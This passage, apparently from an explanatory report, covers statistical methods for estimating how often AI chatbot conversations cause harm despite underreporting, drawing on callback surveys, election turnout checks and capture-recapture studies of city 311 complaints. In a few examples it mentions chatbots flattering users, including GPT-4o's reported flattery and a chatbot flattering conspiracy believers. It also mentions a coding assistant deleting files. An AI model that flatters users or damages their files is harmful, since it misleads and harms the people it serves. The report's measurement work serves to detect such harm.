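The errors in the table are lopsided. Two answers too few lower the estimate by 0.1 points, while six too many raise it by more than 25 points. An interval of two standard errors each way is symmetric, so it cannot show this. For the rare harm, the standard error is 0.18 points and the usual interval runs from about 0.15% to 0.85%. The lower end is implausible because 0.38% of the sample said yes, and the upper end understates how high the rate could be.

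A likelihood interval is better. For each possible harm rate, the provider finds the response chances that best fit the counts, and it includes the rate in the interval if that fit is not significantly worse than the best fit overall. In the main example, this gives about 4.2% to 7%, a little higher than the usual interval. For the rare harm, it gives about 0.3% to just over 50%, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes but correctly shows how little the provider can learn from these counts.

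Miao and colleagues suggest either the usual interval or the bootstrap. For a bootstrap, the provider draws 10,000 records at random from its 10,000, putting each one back before drawing the next, and recalculates the harm rate. It repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. The records it draws from must include people who never answered. If some users have several conversations in the sample, the provider should draw users rather than conversations, because one person's answers tend to be similar. In the rare-harm example, the upper end of a bootstrap interval would also be in the tens of percent.

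Better software solves only part of the problem. According to *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions*, one standard procedure for fitting Alho's logistic model may never converge. *Semiparametric inference for inequality measures under nonignorable nonresponse using callback data* gives a procedure in which no step worsens the fit. The procedure maximises the full likelihood, which avoids the instability of dividing by very small estimated response probabilities.

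For a two-round yes-or-no survey without characteristics, though, the full likelihood gives the same answer as the algebra, because the model can match all the counts exactly. Fourteen harmed answers would still produce 26%. Likelihood methods also depend on the model's assumptions. *A semiparametric two-sample homogeneity test with nonignorable nonresponse using callback data*, which uses a likelihood-based test, cautions that a wrong callback model may affect its results.

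### Getting enough answers from harmed people

For a provider planning a survey, the number of harmed people who will answer in round two matters more than the total number of answers. With the invented response rates, about 80 such answers keep the standard error to roughly a ninth of the harm rate. Getting that many takes 10,000 requests at a harm rate of 5% and 100,000 at 0.5%.

Small studies may not even establish whether late respondents differ from early ones. *How much can we learn about missing data?* (Jackson, White and Leese, 2010) examines a psychiatric trial with several hundred participants. Interviewers needed only one contact attempt for 42% of participants. Participants who needed more attempts tended to report worse health, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

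Second-round answers get large weights because so few people give them. If the second request in the rare-harm example worked as well as the first, 12 harmed users would answer it instead of 8, and the standard error would fall from 0.18 to 0.10 points. Displaying the second request for longer could therefore help more than a bigger sample, as long as it doesn't change the response odds ratio.

**Sampling where harm is more likely.** Suppose a language model screens the logs and flags 5% of conversations, which contain 80% of the harm. The provider sends 5,000 requests about flagged conversations and 5,000 about the rest. In the flagged group, 8% of users were harmed, so the provider can expect 240 answers from harmed users in the first round and 64 in the second.

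Only about four harmed people in the unflagged group will answer, which is far too few for a separate calculation. But the provider can use the flagged group's response odds ratio to estimate the unflagged group's harm rate, then weight the two groups' rates by 5% and 95%. The standard error is then about 0.08 points. This assumes that harm affects response equally in both groups, which may be wrong if the screen misses the same subtle harms that users tend to miss.

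Pooling ten weeks of data on the rare harm would give 300 first-round and 80 second-round yeses, as many as the main example has in one week. But the estimate would be a ten-week average, which could hide a bad model update in week six. As a compromise, the provider can pool only the response odds ratio and let the harm rate differ from week to week. Each weekly estimate then relies mainly on all 38 of that week's yeses rather than on the 8 from the second round, and its standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. The provider should still let general willingness to answer vary by week, and it should restart the pooling if it changes the wording or placement of the request.

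Using known characteristics can improve precision as well as reduce bias. In the turnout study, it narrowed the doubly robust 95% interval from 41 points wide to 26.

#### When there is no stable solution

Sometimes the counts are too small for these calculations. If no harmed person answers in round one but some do in round two, the equation has no solution. If some answer in round one and none in round two, the solution wrongly implies that every harmed person has already answered. For the rare harm, the estimated rate would then be 0.3%.

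One way to check the estimate's stability is to add one or two harmed answers to round two, then remove one or two, recalculating each time. In the main example, two extra answers change the estimate by a little over 0.1 points. In the rare-harm example with 12 harmed answers, two more multiply the estimate by 17. A provider whose estimate is this unstable should not publish a single figure. It can report the number of people who said yes, give the likelihood interval however wide it is, and state that the survey did not produce a stable estimate. Publishing only the surveys whose estimates look precise would bias the record, because a survey that happens to get too few late yes answers makes the system look safer and the estimate look more precise than it should.

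## How well the method has worked in surveys

In most surveys, researchers never learn how nonrespondents would have answered, so they cannot tell whether a correction for nonresponse worked. Elections are an exception because officials count the votes. Li and colleagues' study of turnout in the 2020 US presidential election is therefore the best available test of the callback method.

### Turnout in the 2020 election

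The survey team randomly assigned each person one of four versions of its questionnaire, and only two versions asked about both politics and personal characteristics. Li and colleagues analysed the 3,892 people who received either of those two. Of these, 1,312 answered the first mailing, 495 answered the second and 2,085 answered neither. The table compares the estimates with official turnout among eligible voters, which was 66.4%. Most of the estimates come from the study's preprint, *Correction for nonignorable nonresponse bias in the estimation of turnout* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025).

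| Method | Estimated turnout | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents alone | 86.2% | |
| Assuming answers are missing at random | 80.6% | |
| Continuum of resistance | 84.2% | |
| Callbacks, weighting | 66.5% | 54.8% to 78.1% |
| Callbacks, doubly robust | 65.9% | 52.8% to 79.0% |
| Official turnout | 66.4% | |

The three methods that ignored callbacks or used them only to find late respondents were off by at least 14 percentage points. Both callback estimates in the table were within one point. The third callback estimator, imputation, was somewhat less accurate, and Li and colleagues suspect that their model of the second-round answers was wrong.

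The intervals are very wide, though. The doubly robust estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 50 people who all answered. Non-voters were the group reluctant to respond, so the survey resembles the invented example of an embarrassing harm, which also had a large margin of error. The near-perfect match was partly luck, because even an unbiased method with a standard error of nearly 7 points would come within half a point of the truth only about 6% of the time. The stronger evidence for the method is that its interval includes the official figure and excludes the estimates from all three simpler methods.

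Knowing the true turnout also allows a check of the assumption of stableness of resistance, which the survey data alone could not test. The study's weighted percentages imply that voters' odds of answering were about 6.6 times those of non-voters in the first round and about 6.1 times in the second. This rough calculation ignores differences such as age and education, but it suggests that the assumption was nearly right. Even so, the small change in the ratio would lower the simple two-group estimate to roughly 64%.

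#### What people say about voting

Li and colleagues relied on people's own reports of whether they had voted. Some non-voters claim to have voted, and callbacks cannot correct that, so the method estimates the share of people who would say they had voted if everyone answered. If one non-voter in ten would make a false claim, that share would be 69.8%, and a method that worked perfectly should have given an estimate above the official turnout. The interval is wide enough to include this figure too.

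Li and colleagues think false claims may be less of a problem in a postal survey after the election than in surveys before it. The American National Election Studies, which ran the survey, used to check answers against voting records, but stopped because checking was expensive and the records also contained errors.

#### One success and one weak result

Official turnout was public long before this analysis, so the researchers could see how close each model came. But their result doesn't seem to depend on one modelling choice. An earlier version of the preprint used fewer education categories, left out ethnicity and handled unsure respondents differently, and it put turnout at 66.6%. The researchers also let the response odds ratio differ moderately between rounds, and the estimate stayed below the 86.2% figure for respondents alone. This second check supports the direction of the correction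 more than its size, since any estimate below 86.2% would pass.

In the same survey, the method did less well at estimating Donald Trump's share of the vote. He won 46.8%, but only 41.6% of the voters who responded said they had chosen him. The doubly robust callback estimate was 42.8%, which removed less than a quarter of the error. Its interval, from 36.3% to 49.3%, included both the true share and the uncorrected one.

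The continuum of resistance gave 41.7%, almost the same as respondents alone, so Trump's share must have been similar among early and late respondents. The callback method relies on differences between those groups, so it had little information with which to correct the estimate. If some Trump voters would have ignored any number of mailings, for instance, they would not have affected the answers in either round. Li and colleagues point to research by Michael Bailey on approval of Trump, in which nonignorable nonresponse showed up only after he accounted for region and party. They could not do the same because their census data did not include those characteristics in the form they needed.

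A provider could therefore send the same two requests to the same users and get a good estimate for one harm but a poor one for another. If the method worked for invented citations, for example, that would be little evidence that it works for encouragement of self-harm.

### Household spending and income

Two further applications used the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, but neither had a true value to check the estimates against. Miao and colleagues used data from the last quarter of 2018. They removed 277 households with extreme spending, which left 9,709. Of these, 1,992 answered within two contact attempts, 3,287 answered later and 4,430 never answered.

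Average housing expenditure rose with the number of attempts needed to get an answer. The doubly robust estimate of typical housing expenditure was about 9% higher than the figure for respondents alone. In the model, a household that spent twice as much on housing had about 15% lower odds of answering. Miao and colleagues suggest that people with expensive homes are harder to reach through home visits, one of the survey's main methods. They found that spending on utilities, fuels and public services had no clear effect on whether a household answered.

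*Semiparametric inference for inequality measures under nonignorable nonresponse using callback data* found a similar pattern in data from early 2024. Of 10,273 households, 54.5% never answered, and households with more money were less likely to answer. The callback estimate of median annual resources after tax was $74,350 (95% interval $69,870 to $78,820), compared with $67,370 among respondents. Correcting for nonresponse also slightly lowered the estimated Gini index of inequality, from 0.455 to 0.445.

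The agreement between the two applications is encouraging because they used different years and measures and somewhat different models. But they relied on the same survey and closely related assumptions, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

Both analyses also grouped many attempts into one late round. In the 2018 data, this round ran from the third attempt to about the thirtieth. Grouping can change the response odds ratio even if the answer has the same effect on response at every attempt. For example, if 40% of harmed users and 10% of unharmed users answer each request they receive, the ratio is 6. If a provider treats two requests as one round, 64% of harmed users and 19% of unharmed users answer in that round, and the ratio becomes 7.6. The distortion is small when the answer has only a weak effect on response, as it did for housing expenditure. An AI provider that expects a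 strong effect should put the same number of requests in each of the two rounds it compares and keep the conditions as similar as possible.

### Do late respondents resemble people who never answer?

The continuum of resistance performed poorly in the turnout study, but evidence from other surveys is mixed. Miao and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by I-Fen Lin and Nora Cate Schaeffer as part of the conflicting evidence. *The Effect of Low Survey Response Rates on Estimates of Alcohol Consumption* describes a survey that partly supported the idea. Among current drinkers, 31.5% of late respondents were binge drinkers, compared with 18.7% of early ones. Late respondents were demographically similar to people who never replied, but people who explicitly refused were more like earlier respondents.

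Late answers may thus be a reasonable guide to how hard-to-reach people would answer, but a poor one for people who refuse. This is another reason for an AI provider to record dismissed requests separately from requests that nobody saw.

Repeated attempts do not necessarily make a sample more representative. In the turnout survey, men's estimated odds of answering were 65% of women's after the first mailing and 50% after the second, with other characteristics held equal. The second mailing may have worsened the gender imbalance, although the margins of error are wide. In a Norwegian health survey, by contrast, the last people to answer were closer to the invited sample in age and sex than the first were.

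#### A warning from an online survey

That Norwegian survey is the closest of these examples to a survey of chatbot users. *Revisiting the continuum of resistance model in the digital age* (Clarsen, Skogen and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that invited 38,458 people by email and text message. The survey team sent reminders about one and two weeks later, and 41.5% of those invited answered. Clarsen and colleagues expected late respondents to report worse health, but the three waves of answers differed by at most 2.6 percentage points on any health measure.

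People who never answered may still have been less healthy than those who did. Clarsen and colleagues had no health data for them, but an earlier study in the same county had found substantially more mental and physical disorders among nonrespondents. Similarity between waves can also be misleading. Education levels differed only slightly from wave to wave, yet 52% of respondents had been to university or college, compared with 35% of the county's residents.

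If people who never respond differ from those who do, but early and late respondents are alike, the callback method and the continuum of resistance both fail, because comparing early and late respondents reveals no bias to correct.

In the Norwegian survey, the share of respondents with high mental distress was 11.5% in the first wave, 9.9% in the second and 12.3% in the third, and both changes were statistically significant. If the response odds ratio were the same in all three waves, this share could only keep rising, keep falling or stay level, apart from chance variation. The fall and later rise are therefore evidence that the ratio changed between waves.

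Applying the two-round formula to the published figures gives very different answers depending on the pair of waves:

| Waves assumed to have the same response odds ratio | Estimated share of all invited people with high distress |
|---|---|
| First and second | About 7% |
| Second and third | About 35% |

Among respondents, the share was about 11%. These rough calculations don't use the survey's weights or adjust for age and sex, and the 35% has a particularly wide margin of error. But even with almost 16,000 respondents, far more than most providers could expect from a similar exercise, the two estimates point in opposite directions, and a provider that stopped after two rounds would have seen only the first estimate.

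### A callback model that did not help

*Errors in the Recorded Number of Call Attempts*, by Biemer, Chen and Wang, reports a disappointing result from the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Interviewers for this survey visit people's homes and, before choosing whom to interview, ask a household member for the age, sex, race and ethnicity of everyone there. The survey team therefore knows these facts even about people who later refuse to be interviewed.

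To test the method, Biemer and colleagues took 85,034 people selected for interviews in 2006 and treated one known characteristic at a time as missing for everyone who had not been interviewed. They then tried to recover the characteristic's true distribution from the contact records. The table shows some results for their simplest callback model and for an ordinary adjustment that used the other characteristics but not the callbacks.

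| Group | True share | Ordinary adjustment | Callback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48.2% | 47.1% | 48.0% |
| Hispanic people | 13.8% | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Aged 18 to 25 | 13.2% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Aged 50 or over | 35.9% | 31.7% | 31.0% |

The callback model did better for men but worse for the other three groups. Across all 12 groups examined, the ordinary adjustment missed by an average of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the three callback models.

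These models treated reaching someone and persuading them to take part as separate steps, and did not assume that a person's resistance was stable. They allowed the hidden characteristic to affect the chance of reaching a person, but assumed it had no effect on whether that person then agreed to an interview. Biemer and colleagues also tried a version without this restriction. It fitted the data much better but gave much worse estimates, which made them doubt the accuracy of the contact records.

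#### Missing call attempts

A survey of 653 interviewers received 601 replies. Interviewers often failed to record contact attempts, for example when they drove past a home and saw that nobody was in. Some had an incentive to leave out failed visits, because supervisors might close a case after too many. Others did not want to look inefficient.

Biemer and colleagues then simulated the effect of these omissions. In their main example, the true share of people with a characteristic such as drug use was 15%. People with the characteristic agreed to 75% of interviews once an interviewer reached them, compared with 85% for everyone else.

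| Whose attempts went unrecorded | Estimate if 5% were missing | Estimate if 20% were missing |
|---|---|---|
| People who were interviewed | 17.9% | 27.6% |
| People who refused or were never reached | 12.6% | 11.3% |
| Everyone | 15.1% | 15.2% |

Errors in recording contact attempts had almost no effect on the result when they affected everyone equally. But when interviewers left out attempts only for people who eventually took part, even a small error rate distorted the result. This could happen in practice, because the more visits it takes to persuade someone, the more chances the interviewer has to forget to record one.

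Automatic logging removes the interviewers' motives for leaving out attempts, but software can still lose events or assign an answer to the wrong request. The two-round calculation is less sensitive to misassigned answers. Suppose the invented provider's software records 20% of the second-round answers as first-round answers. The estimated harm rate falls from 5% to 4.9% if the error affects harmed and unharmed users equally, and to 4.3% if it affects only harmed users. The estimate could be off by more if the software fails to record who received a request.

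### Why AI harm is a harder case

In the turnout study, most of the electorate had voted, but non-voters still made up a third. Every household that answered the spending surveys gave a usable amount. Many AI harms affect fewer than one user in twenty, so a survey of the same size would produce far fewer informative answers.

Low response rates are probably a bigger obstacle. In the turnout survey, nearly half of the people analysed answered one of the two mailings. Chatbot ratings are often much rarer. If everyone's odds of answering in the invented survey were a tenth as high, about 65 harmed and 232 unharmed users would answer the first request, and 27 harmed and 102 unharmed users would answer the second. Those counts still give an estimate of about 5%, but if three more harmed users answered the second request, the estimate would rise to more than 75%.

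The reason is that the two groups' ratios of first-round to second-round answers are now about 2.4 and 2.3, compared with 3.75 and 2.5 in the original example, even though harm has the same effect on the odds of answering. Chance can easily reverse such a small difference. A provider with a low response rate would need a much larger sample, or a more effective way of asking, to learn much from callbacks.

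A question about harm is also harder to answer accurately than one about voting or rent, because some harmed users do not know that they were harmed. Providers could make unharmed users less likely to skip the question by including it in a general survey about the product, as the election researchers did with their question about voting.

Finally, the survey teams chose whom to contact and when, and they knew who had not answered. When an AI user complains twice without being asked, the provider has two reports from that user but no record of trying to contact everyone else a second time.

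## Using repeated reports that users file unprompted

A provider that has never surveyed its users may still have thousands of complaints, some filed within minutes and others days later. It can't treat the early and late complaints as two rounds of contact, because only harmed users complain. However, repeated complaints about the same fault can help answer a different question.

### Why volunteered reports break the callback method

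Suppose the provider of the invented chatbot offers a "report" button instead of a survey, and reminds all 10,000 users about it a few days after the conversations. Harmed users behave as they did in the survey, so 300 report at first and 80 more report after the reminder. The users who answered "no" to the survey, 1,900 at first and 760 after the reminder, do nothing because they have nothing to report. *Harm-only reports* like these come only from people who believe they were harmed.

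Unharmed users never report, which violates the positivity condition that Miao and colleagues need. These users' odds of reporting are zero, so the response odds ratio has a zero in its denominator in both rounds. Assuming that the ratio stays the same between rounds therefore gives the provider no usable equation.

In the earlier algebra, d was the odds of answering in the first round divided by the odds in the second. The formula for harmed users still holds:

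harmed users who did not report at first = 300 / (3.75 − d).

In the survey, calculating d also required the unharmed users' answers. With unprompted reports, the provider knows only that 9,700 people did not report at first, not how many of them were unharmed.

| d | Harmed users who did not report at first | All harmed users | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 380 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 109 | 409 | 4.1% |
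| 2.25 | 200 | 500 | 5% |
| 3.5 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 15% |
| 3.7 | 6,000 | 6,300 | 63% |

Every row fits the 300 and the 80 exactly.

#### Assuming an equal chance in both rounds

The provider could assume that d is 1, so that a harmed user who has not yet reported is as likely to report after the reminder as before it. Ecologists make this assumption when they count fish by removal. They catch fish in a closed stretch of stream, hold them out of the water, and fish again with the same effort. The textbook chapter *Abundance* gives the example of 100 fish and a 40% chance of catching each one. The first catch is 40 and the second is 24, which is 40% of the remaining 60.

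The second catch divided by the first is the share of fish that escaped the first time, and this leads to a formula for the total:

total = first² / (first − second) = 40² / (40 − 24) = 100.

For the reports, the same formula gives 300² / (300 − 80), or about 409 harmful conversations. The true number is 500. The formula implies that harmed users had a 73% chance of reporting each time, when the real chances were 60% at first and 40% after the reminder.

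The estimate can be too low even if each user's willingness to report stays the same. Suppose that 250 harmed users have a 90% chance of reporting in each round and the other 250 have a 30% chance. The provider receives 300 reports in the first round and 75 in the second, and the formula gives 400 harmed users instead of 500. Most of the users who are likely to report do so in the first round, so the number of reports falls faster than the number of harmed users who haven't reported. Estimates of fish populations have the same problem, because electric fishing gear often catches some sizes more easily than others. Mäntyniemi, Arjas and Romakkaniemi (2005) note that unequal chances of capture tend to make such methods underestimate the population.

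Late discovery has the opposite effect. If enough users discovered their harm between the rounds to raise the second count from 80 to 200, the estimate would rise to 900. Without a reminder, the provider would also have to decide where the first round ended and the second began, and the estimate would depend on that choice.

### Counting failures that nobody has reported

The removal method uses only each person's first report. A *duplicate report*, meaning a further report about a problem that someone has already reported, helps estimate how many problems remain unreported. There are probably few if most known problems have drawn five or six reports, and probably many more if nearly all have drawn only one.

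Ecologists use this reasoning in *capture-recapture*. They might catch 100 fish, mark them, release them, and later catch another 100. If 20 of those have marks, the 100 marked fish are about a fifth of the population, so there are about 500 fish. A provider could do the same with two lists of failures. If it has 100 from its report button and 100 from online forums, and 20 are on both lists, it would estimate 500 failures in total.

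A "failure" is a fault that many users can encounter, such as a chatbot giving the wrong dose to everyone who asks about a certain medicine. The calculation assumes that failures on one list are no more or less likely than other failures to be on the other list. But a conspicuous failure is likely to be on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

#### Chao's lower bound

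One list is enough if it shows how many reports each failure drew. Anne Chao proposed a simple formula in 1987, which *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) gives as

total ≥ n + f₁² / (2f₂),

where n is the number of failures with at least one report, f₁ is the number with exactly one, and f₂ is the number with exactly two.

Suppose users have reported 300 faulty outputs from a chatbot that shows each output to many people. Users reported 240 of these once, 48 twice, and 12 three or more times. The formula gives an estimate of 240² / (2 × 48) = 600 unreported faulty outputs, so the estimated total is at least 900.

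The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events happen when they arrive at a steady average rate. If each output draws λ reports on average, the shares that draw none, one and two are

e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2.

Squaring the share with one report and dividing by twice the share with two reports gives e^(−λ), the share with no reports. The provider can therefore calculate the size of the missing group from the sizes of the groups with one and two reports.

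If some outputs draw reports more readily than others, the same calculation gives too small a number, sometimes far too small, so its result is a lower bound. For example, about 345 conspicuous outputs averaging 0.7 reports each and about 1,327 obscure ones averaging 0.1 would also produce 240 outputs with one report, 48 with two and 12 with more, but the total would be about 1,670 instead of 900. *Population size estimation based upon ratios of recapture probabilities* (2011) calls such differences arguably the main challenge in this kind of estimation.

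*A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches to estimating the size of hidden* (2009) compares Chao's estimator with Daniel Zelterman's, which gives 910 here. The two estimates are often close, but both rely on the same two counts, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Neither can count failures that no user would report. If the chatbot also gave 2,000 pleasant but false answers that every user believed, the counts would be the same. The guide to the software package *singleRcapture* (2024) therefore recommends interpreting such an estimate as the number of *observable* cases.

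#### When one report affects the next

Chao's formula is a lower bound only if the reports about a failure are independent. The *singleRcapture* guide calls this a rather naive assumption in many applications. With police records, for instance, a first arrest may prevent a second by putting the person in prison.

Reports to an AI provider can have a similar effect, because a competent provider fixes what users report. A quick fix can prevent a second report, which raises the estimate. Suppose that 40 of the 240 outputs with one report would have drawn a second if the provider had not fixed them first. Without those fixes, 200 outputs would have had one report and 88 would have had two, and the formula would have given about 527 outputs instead of 900.

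Statisticians call an excess of single reports *one-inflation*. In simulations, *Two-step semiparametric empirical likelihood inference from capture-recapture data with missing covariates* (2025) found that ignoring one-inflation made estimates too high, and that a model that allowed for it gave accurate confidence intervals. But the analyst has to know that one-inflation is present, and unreported failures can also produce many single reports.

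A widely shared post about a failure can prompt dozens of people to report it, which makes reporting look more thorough than it is.

### Street problems in New York and Chicago

Cities have collected complaints for longer than AI companies have. New York's 311 system receives more than three million requests a year about potholes, fallen trees and similar problems. City officials don't know how many problems go unreported or when the reported ones began.

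Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports to estimate how quickly residents report a problem once it exists. They first proved that counting distinct reported problems isn't enough to estimate this, since a higher count can mean either more problems or more reporting.

#### Starting the clock at the first report

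In their model, a problem begins at an unknown time and lasts until someone fixes it. While it lasts, different people report it independently at an average rate of λ reports a day, so the average wait for the first report is 1/λ days.

Nobody can observe that first wait, because nobody recorded when the branch fell. But a Poisson process has no memory, so the wait from the first report to the second has the same distribution as the wait from the fall to the first report. The first report proves that the problem exists, and later reports from other people reveal how fast people report it. The estimate is

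λ = number of later reports / total time spent watching after the first report.

Suppose a city watches three fallen branches for 4, 6 and 10 days after their first reports and receives two, one and one further reports. That is four reports in a total of 20 days, or 0.2 a day per branch. At that rate, the average branch would have lain there for five days before anyone reported it.

It is difficult to decide when to stop counting reports of a problem. A city inspects some problems within a day and others after months, and it may inspect sooner when more people complain. The stopping time therefore depends on the reporting rate that the city is trying to estimate. Liu and colleagues' main theorem shows that this can be ignored as long as the decision to stop depends on that rate only through the reports received so far. The task is then to estimate an ordinary Poisson rate, for which many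 methods exist.

Some stopping rules violate the theorem's conditions. If the city always stopped just before the second report, it would count zero later reports however fast they came. In a simulation with a true rate of 2, a valid stopping time gave an estimate of about 2, while stopping at the last report gave estimates of around 8.6 to 9. Counting the distinct problems gave anything from 1.2 to 6, depending on how many there were.

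#### What the data showed

The New York data consisted of 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. The parks department had inspected 63% of these and marked duplicates only among the inspected requests. After cleaning, 81,638 separate problems remained. Liu and colleagues tracked each problem from its first report until the department inspected it or ordered work, for up to 100 days. They repeated the analysis on 949,352 requests to Chicago's transport and water departments.

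Residents reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees. The table shows the estimated average wait for a first report in two of New York's boroughs.

| Tree problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, highest risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, moderately high risk score | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement, lower risk score | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

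Reporting speeds varied more between smaller areas. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems about three times as fast as those in Queens. New Yorkers reported problems faster in areas that were denser, richer and whiter and had more college graduates. Reporting speeds also varied widely between areas of Chicago, where residents were quickest to report open fire hydrants.

These figures depend on an adjustment for one-inflation, an excess of problems reported exactly once. Most tree problems drew only one report, a larger share than a simple Poisson model would predict, so Liu and colleagues assumed that some problems can draw only one. A request to prune a particular tree might be an example. In their model, 66% of problems were of this kind.

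They describe the results without this allowance as similar. That is true for hazards, which residents still reported about four times as fast as illegal damage. But without the allowance, their published coefficients show reporting in Manhattan as only about 3% faster than in Queens, instead of twice as fast. The estimated wait for an average problem with a tree in poor condition also rises from about 25 days to 97. The ranking of hazards is therefore better supported than the borough gap or the absolute delays.

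#### Checking against storms

Storms offer a rare chance to check predicted reporting delays because the time of the damage is roughly known. Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on a normal day. Liu and colleagues measured delays from noon that day and compared those over the next ten days with the predictions of their model, which was trained only on data from before the storm.

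They sorted the problems into 30 groups by predicted delay. The groups' average real and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For individual problems the correlation was only 0.20, and after Tropical Storm Ida in 2021 it was 0.13. They also predicted the time between first and second reports in later data, with a correlation of 0.21 for individual problems.

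The method is thus much better at comparing kinds of problems than at estimating when a particular one occurred. The storm check also covers only damage that somebody reported within ten days, so it tests the speed of reporting and can't show how many fallen trees were never reported to the city.

#### Why they removed repeat callers

A resident who calls every morning until the city removes a branch generates many duplicate reports. Those calls provide no information about how long a new person takes to notice a branch and report it. They also violate the Poisson assumption, because the first call makes the next one more likely.

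The parks department therefore gave Liu and colleagues scrambled versions of callers' names, phone numbers and email addresses, and the researchers deleted repeat reports by the same person about the same problem. Because some callers leave no details, the researchers also tried assuming that all anonymous reports about a problem came from one person, and the estimates barely changed.

### Using neighbours and buildings instead of duplicates

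Researchers can also separate how often harm occurs from how often people report it without using duplicate reports. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used the fact that floods spread across neighbouring areas. An area with no reports probably flooded if there were reports from all its neighbours, and probably stayed dry if there were none from them either. Their model estimates how strongly floods cluster and how the chance that someone reports a flood varies with an area's population, income and other characteristics. It assumes that nobody reports a flood that did not happen.

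Agostini and colleagues tested their model on New York after Ida, using reports from roughly the first four hours to predict which areas would have reports later. They measured how often the model ranked an area with later reports above an area without them, where guessing would score 50%. The model scored 68%, compared with 65% for counting the neighbouring areas that had reports. The improvement is modest, and it applies only to predicting reports, because the researchers had no record of where the floods actually were.

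For a chatbot, the neighbours of a conversation would be others on similar subjects. If several users report a wrong dose for one medicine, users who asked about that medicine but didn't report anything probably got the same wrong answer. But if a chatbot flatters everyone who asks about a certain conspiracy theory and they all enjoy it, none of them will report it, and the model would estimate that no harmful outputs occurred in those conversations.

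Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, studied 1.6 million complaints about heating and hot water in New York. They assumed that a building's structure, such as its age and whether it has a basement, affects whether the heating fails but has no direct effect on whether residents complain. Characteristics of the neighbourhood, such as the share of elderly people, affect complaining. A building with u homes reports a failure if at least one home does, so

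P(building reports | heating failed) = 1 − (1 − p)^u,

where p is the chance that any one home complains. With neighbourhood characteristics at their average values, the fitted p is about 8%. A building with two homes would then report about 15% of the time, one with ten homes 55%, and one with fifty homes 98%.

The estimates depend mostly on the split between structure and neighbourhood, and Boxer and colleagues doubt parts of that split. For example, the model associated higher rents with less reporting, but they suspect that landlords of expensive buildings fix the heating before anyone needs to call the city. In that case, some of the problems the model counts were short-lived.

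Boxer and colleagues also compared the number of calls per home per day among buildings of similar size whose problems lasted a similar time. In both this comparison and their model of whether a building reported at all, reporting was lower where more residents were elderly or spoke an Asian language and little English. Areas with many Spanish speakers who had limited English were associated with more reporting in the model but less in the comparison of calls. The researchers think the model's result reflects the larger buildings in those areas.

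A survey gives some idea of the uncertainty. In 2021, 40% of tenants whose heating had broken down said they had complained to 311, according to citymeetings.nyc's *how do 311 complaint rates compare to detailed surveys and tenant support* (2024), a summary of a council hearing. That is five times the 8% above, but the two figures measure different things. The survey figure covers tenants who had lost heat themselves, whereas the 8% includes homes unaffected by a fault elsewhere in the building.

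A more recent approach relies less on assumptions. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues combined 9.6 million New York reports with about a million city inspections that did not result from complaints. Predictions that used both sources matched inspection results much better than predictions that used either alone. The correlation was 5.3 times as high as with reports only.

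### Shared and private failures in AI systems

Liu and colleagues limit their method mainly to public problems, which people can come across and report independently. They suggest it could work for software bugs but say it does not easily handle private problems, such as food poisoning or bed bugs in a flat, because the people who might report them are likely to talk to each other.

Heating complaints fall in between, because a broken boiler affects a whole building while a broken radiator affects one home. Boxer and colleagues could not tell the two apart. City Limits, a New York news outlet, found that the city had marked most heating complaints during a nine-day cold spell as duplicates. When officials close the first complaint about a building, they close the rest too, so they may close a tenant's complaint about a broken radiator after the boiler is repaired.

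AI systems have both kinds of failure. Shared failures include a chatbot giving the wrong dose to everyone who asks about a medicine, and a bug that makes a coding assistant delete files. Suppose one user reports the wrong dose on Monday, and ten others report it over the next five days, before the provider fixes it. That is two reports a day, so the failure had probably existed for about half a day before the first report. If another failure draws only one more report in the 20 days after the first, failures of that kind may go unnoticed for weeks, and the provider should look for them itself.

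A provider has some advantages over a city here. It can usually identify repeat reports from the same account, and it knows when it released each model version. It should stop counting days when it replaces the version, because including days after the failure has gone would make users look slow to report. Publicity is harder to account for. When users posted examples of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, others presumably went looking for more, so their reports were not independent.

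#### Deciding what counts as the same failure

An address identifies a fallen branch, but reports about a chatbot are harder to match because it can express the same false claim in many ways. The provider has to decide which reports concern the same failure, and Chao's formula is very sensitive to mistakes in those decisions. If the provider fails to match the two reports for 24 of the 48 outputs that drew two, it will count 288 outputs with one report and 24 with two, and the supposed lower bound will rise from 900 to 2,052. Grouping too broadly lowers the estimate. A category such as "bad medical advice" would combine hundreds of separate failures, and the estimated number of unseen failures would fall to almost zero.

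#### Harm in a private conversation

When a user sends their partner a breakup message written by a chatbot, that user may be the only person who could report the conversation. If the user reports it twice, the second report is a follow-up to the first. If the partner also reports it, the two have probably discussed it.

Chao's formula fails in the main example. The provider's 300 reports concern 300 conversations with 300 different users, so f₁ is 300, f₂ is zero, and the formula divides by zero. A common variant that avoids this gives an estimate of 45,150 harmful conversations, which is more than the total of 10,000 conversations.

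The provider could group private conversations by type and treat, for example, "encourages users to leave their partners" as one failure that many users witness independently. This would show how quickly reports of that type arrive, but the provider would still need to know what share of affected users report in order to turn reports into a harm rate.

#### From failures to a harm rate

The speed of reporting is a product of two things:

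reports per day = affected users per day × chance that an affected user reports.

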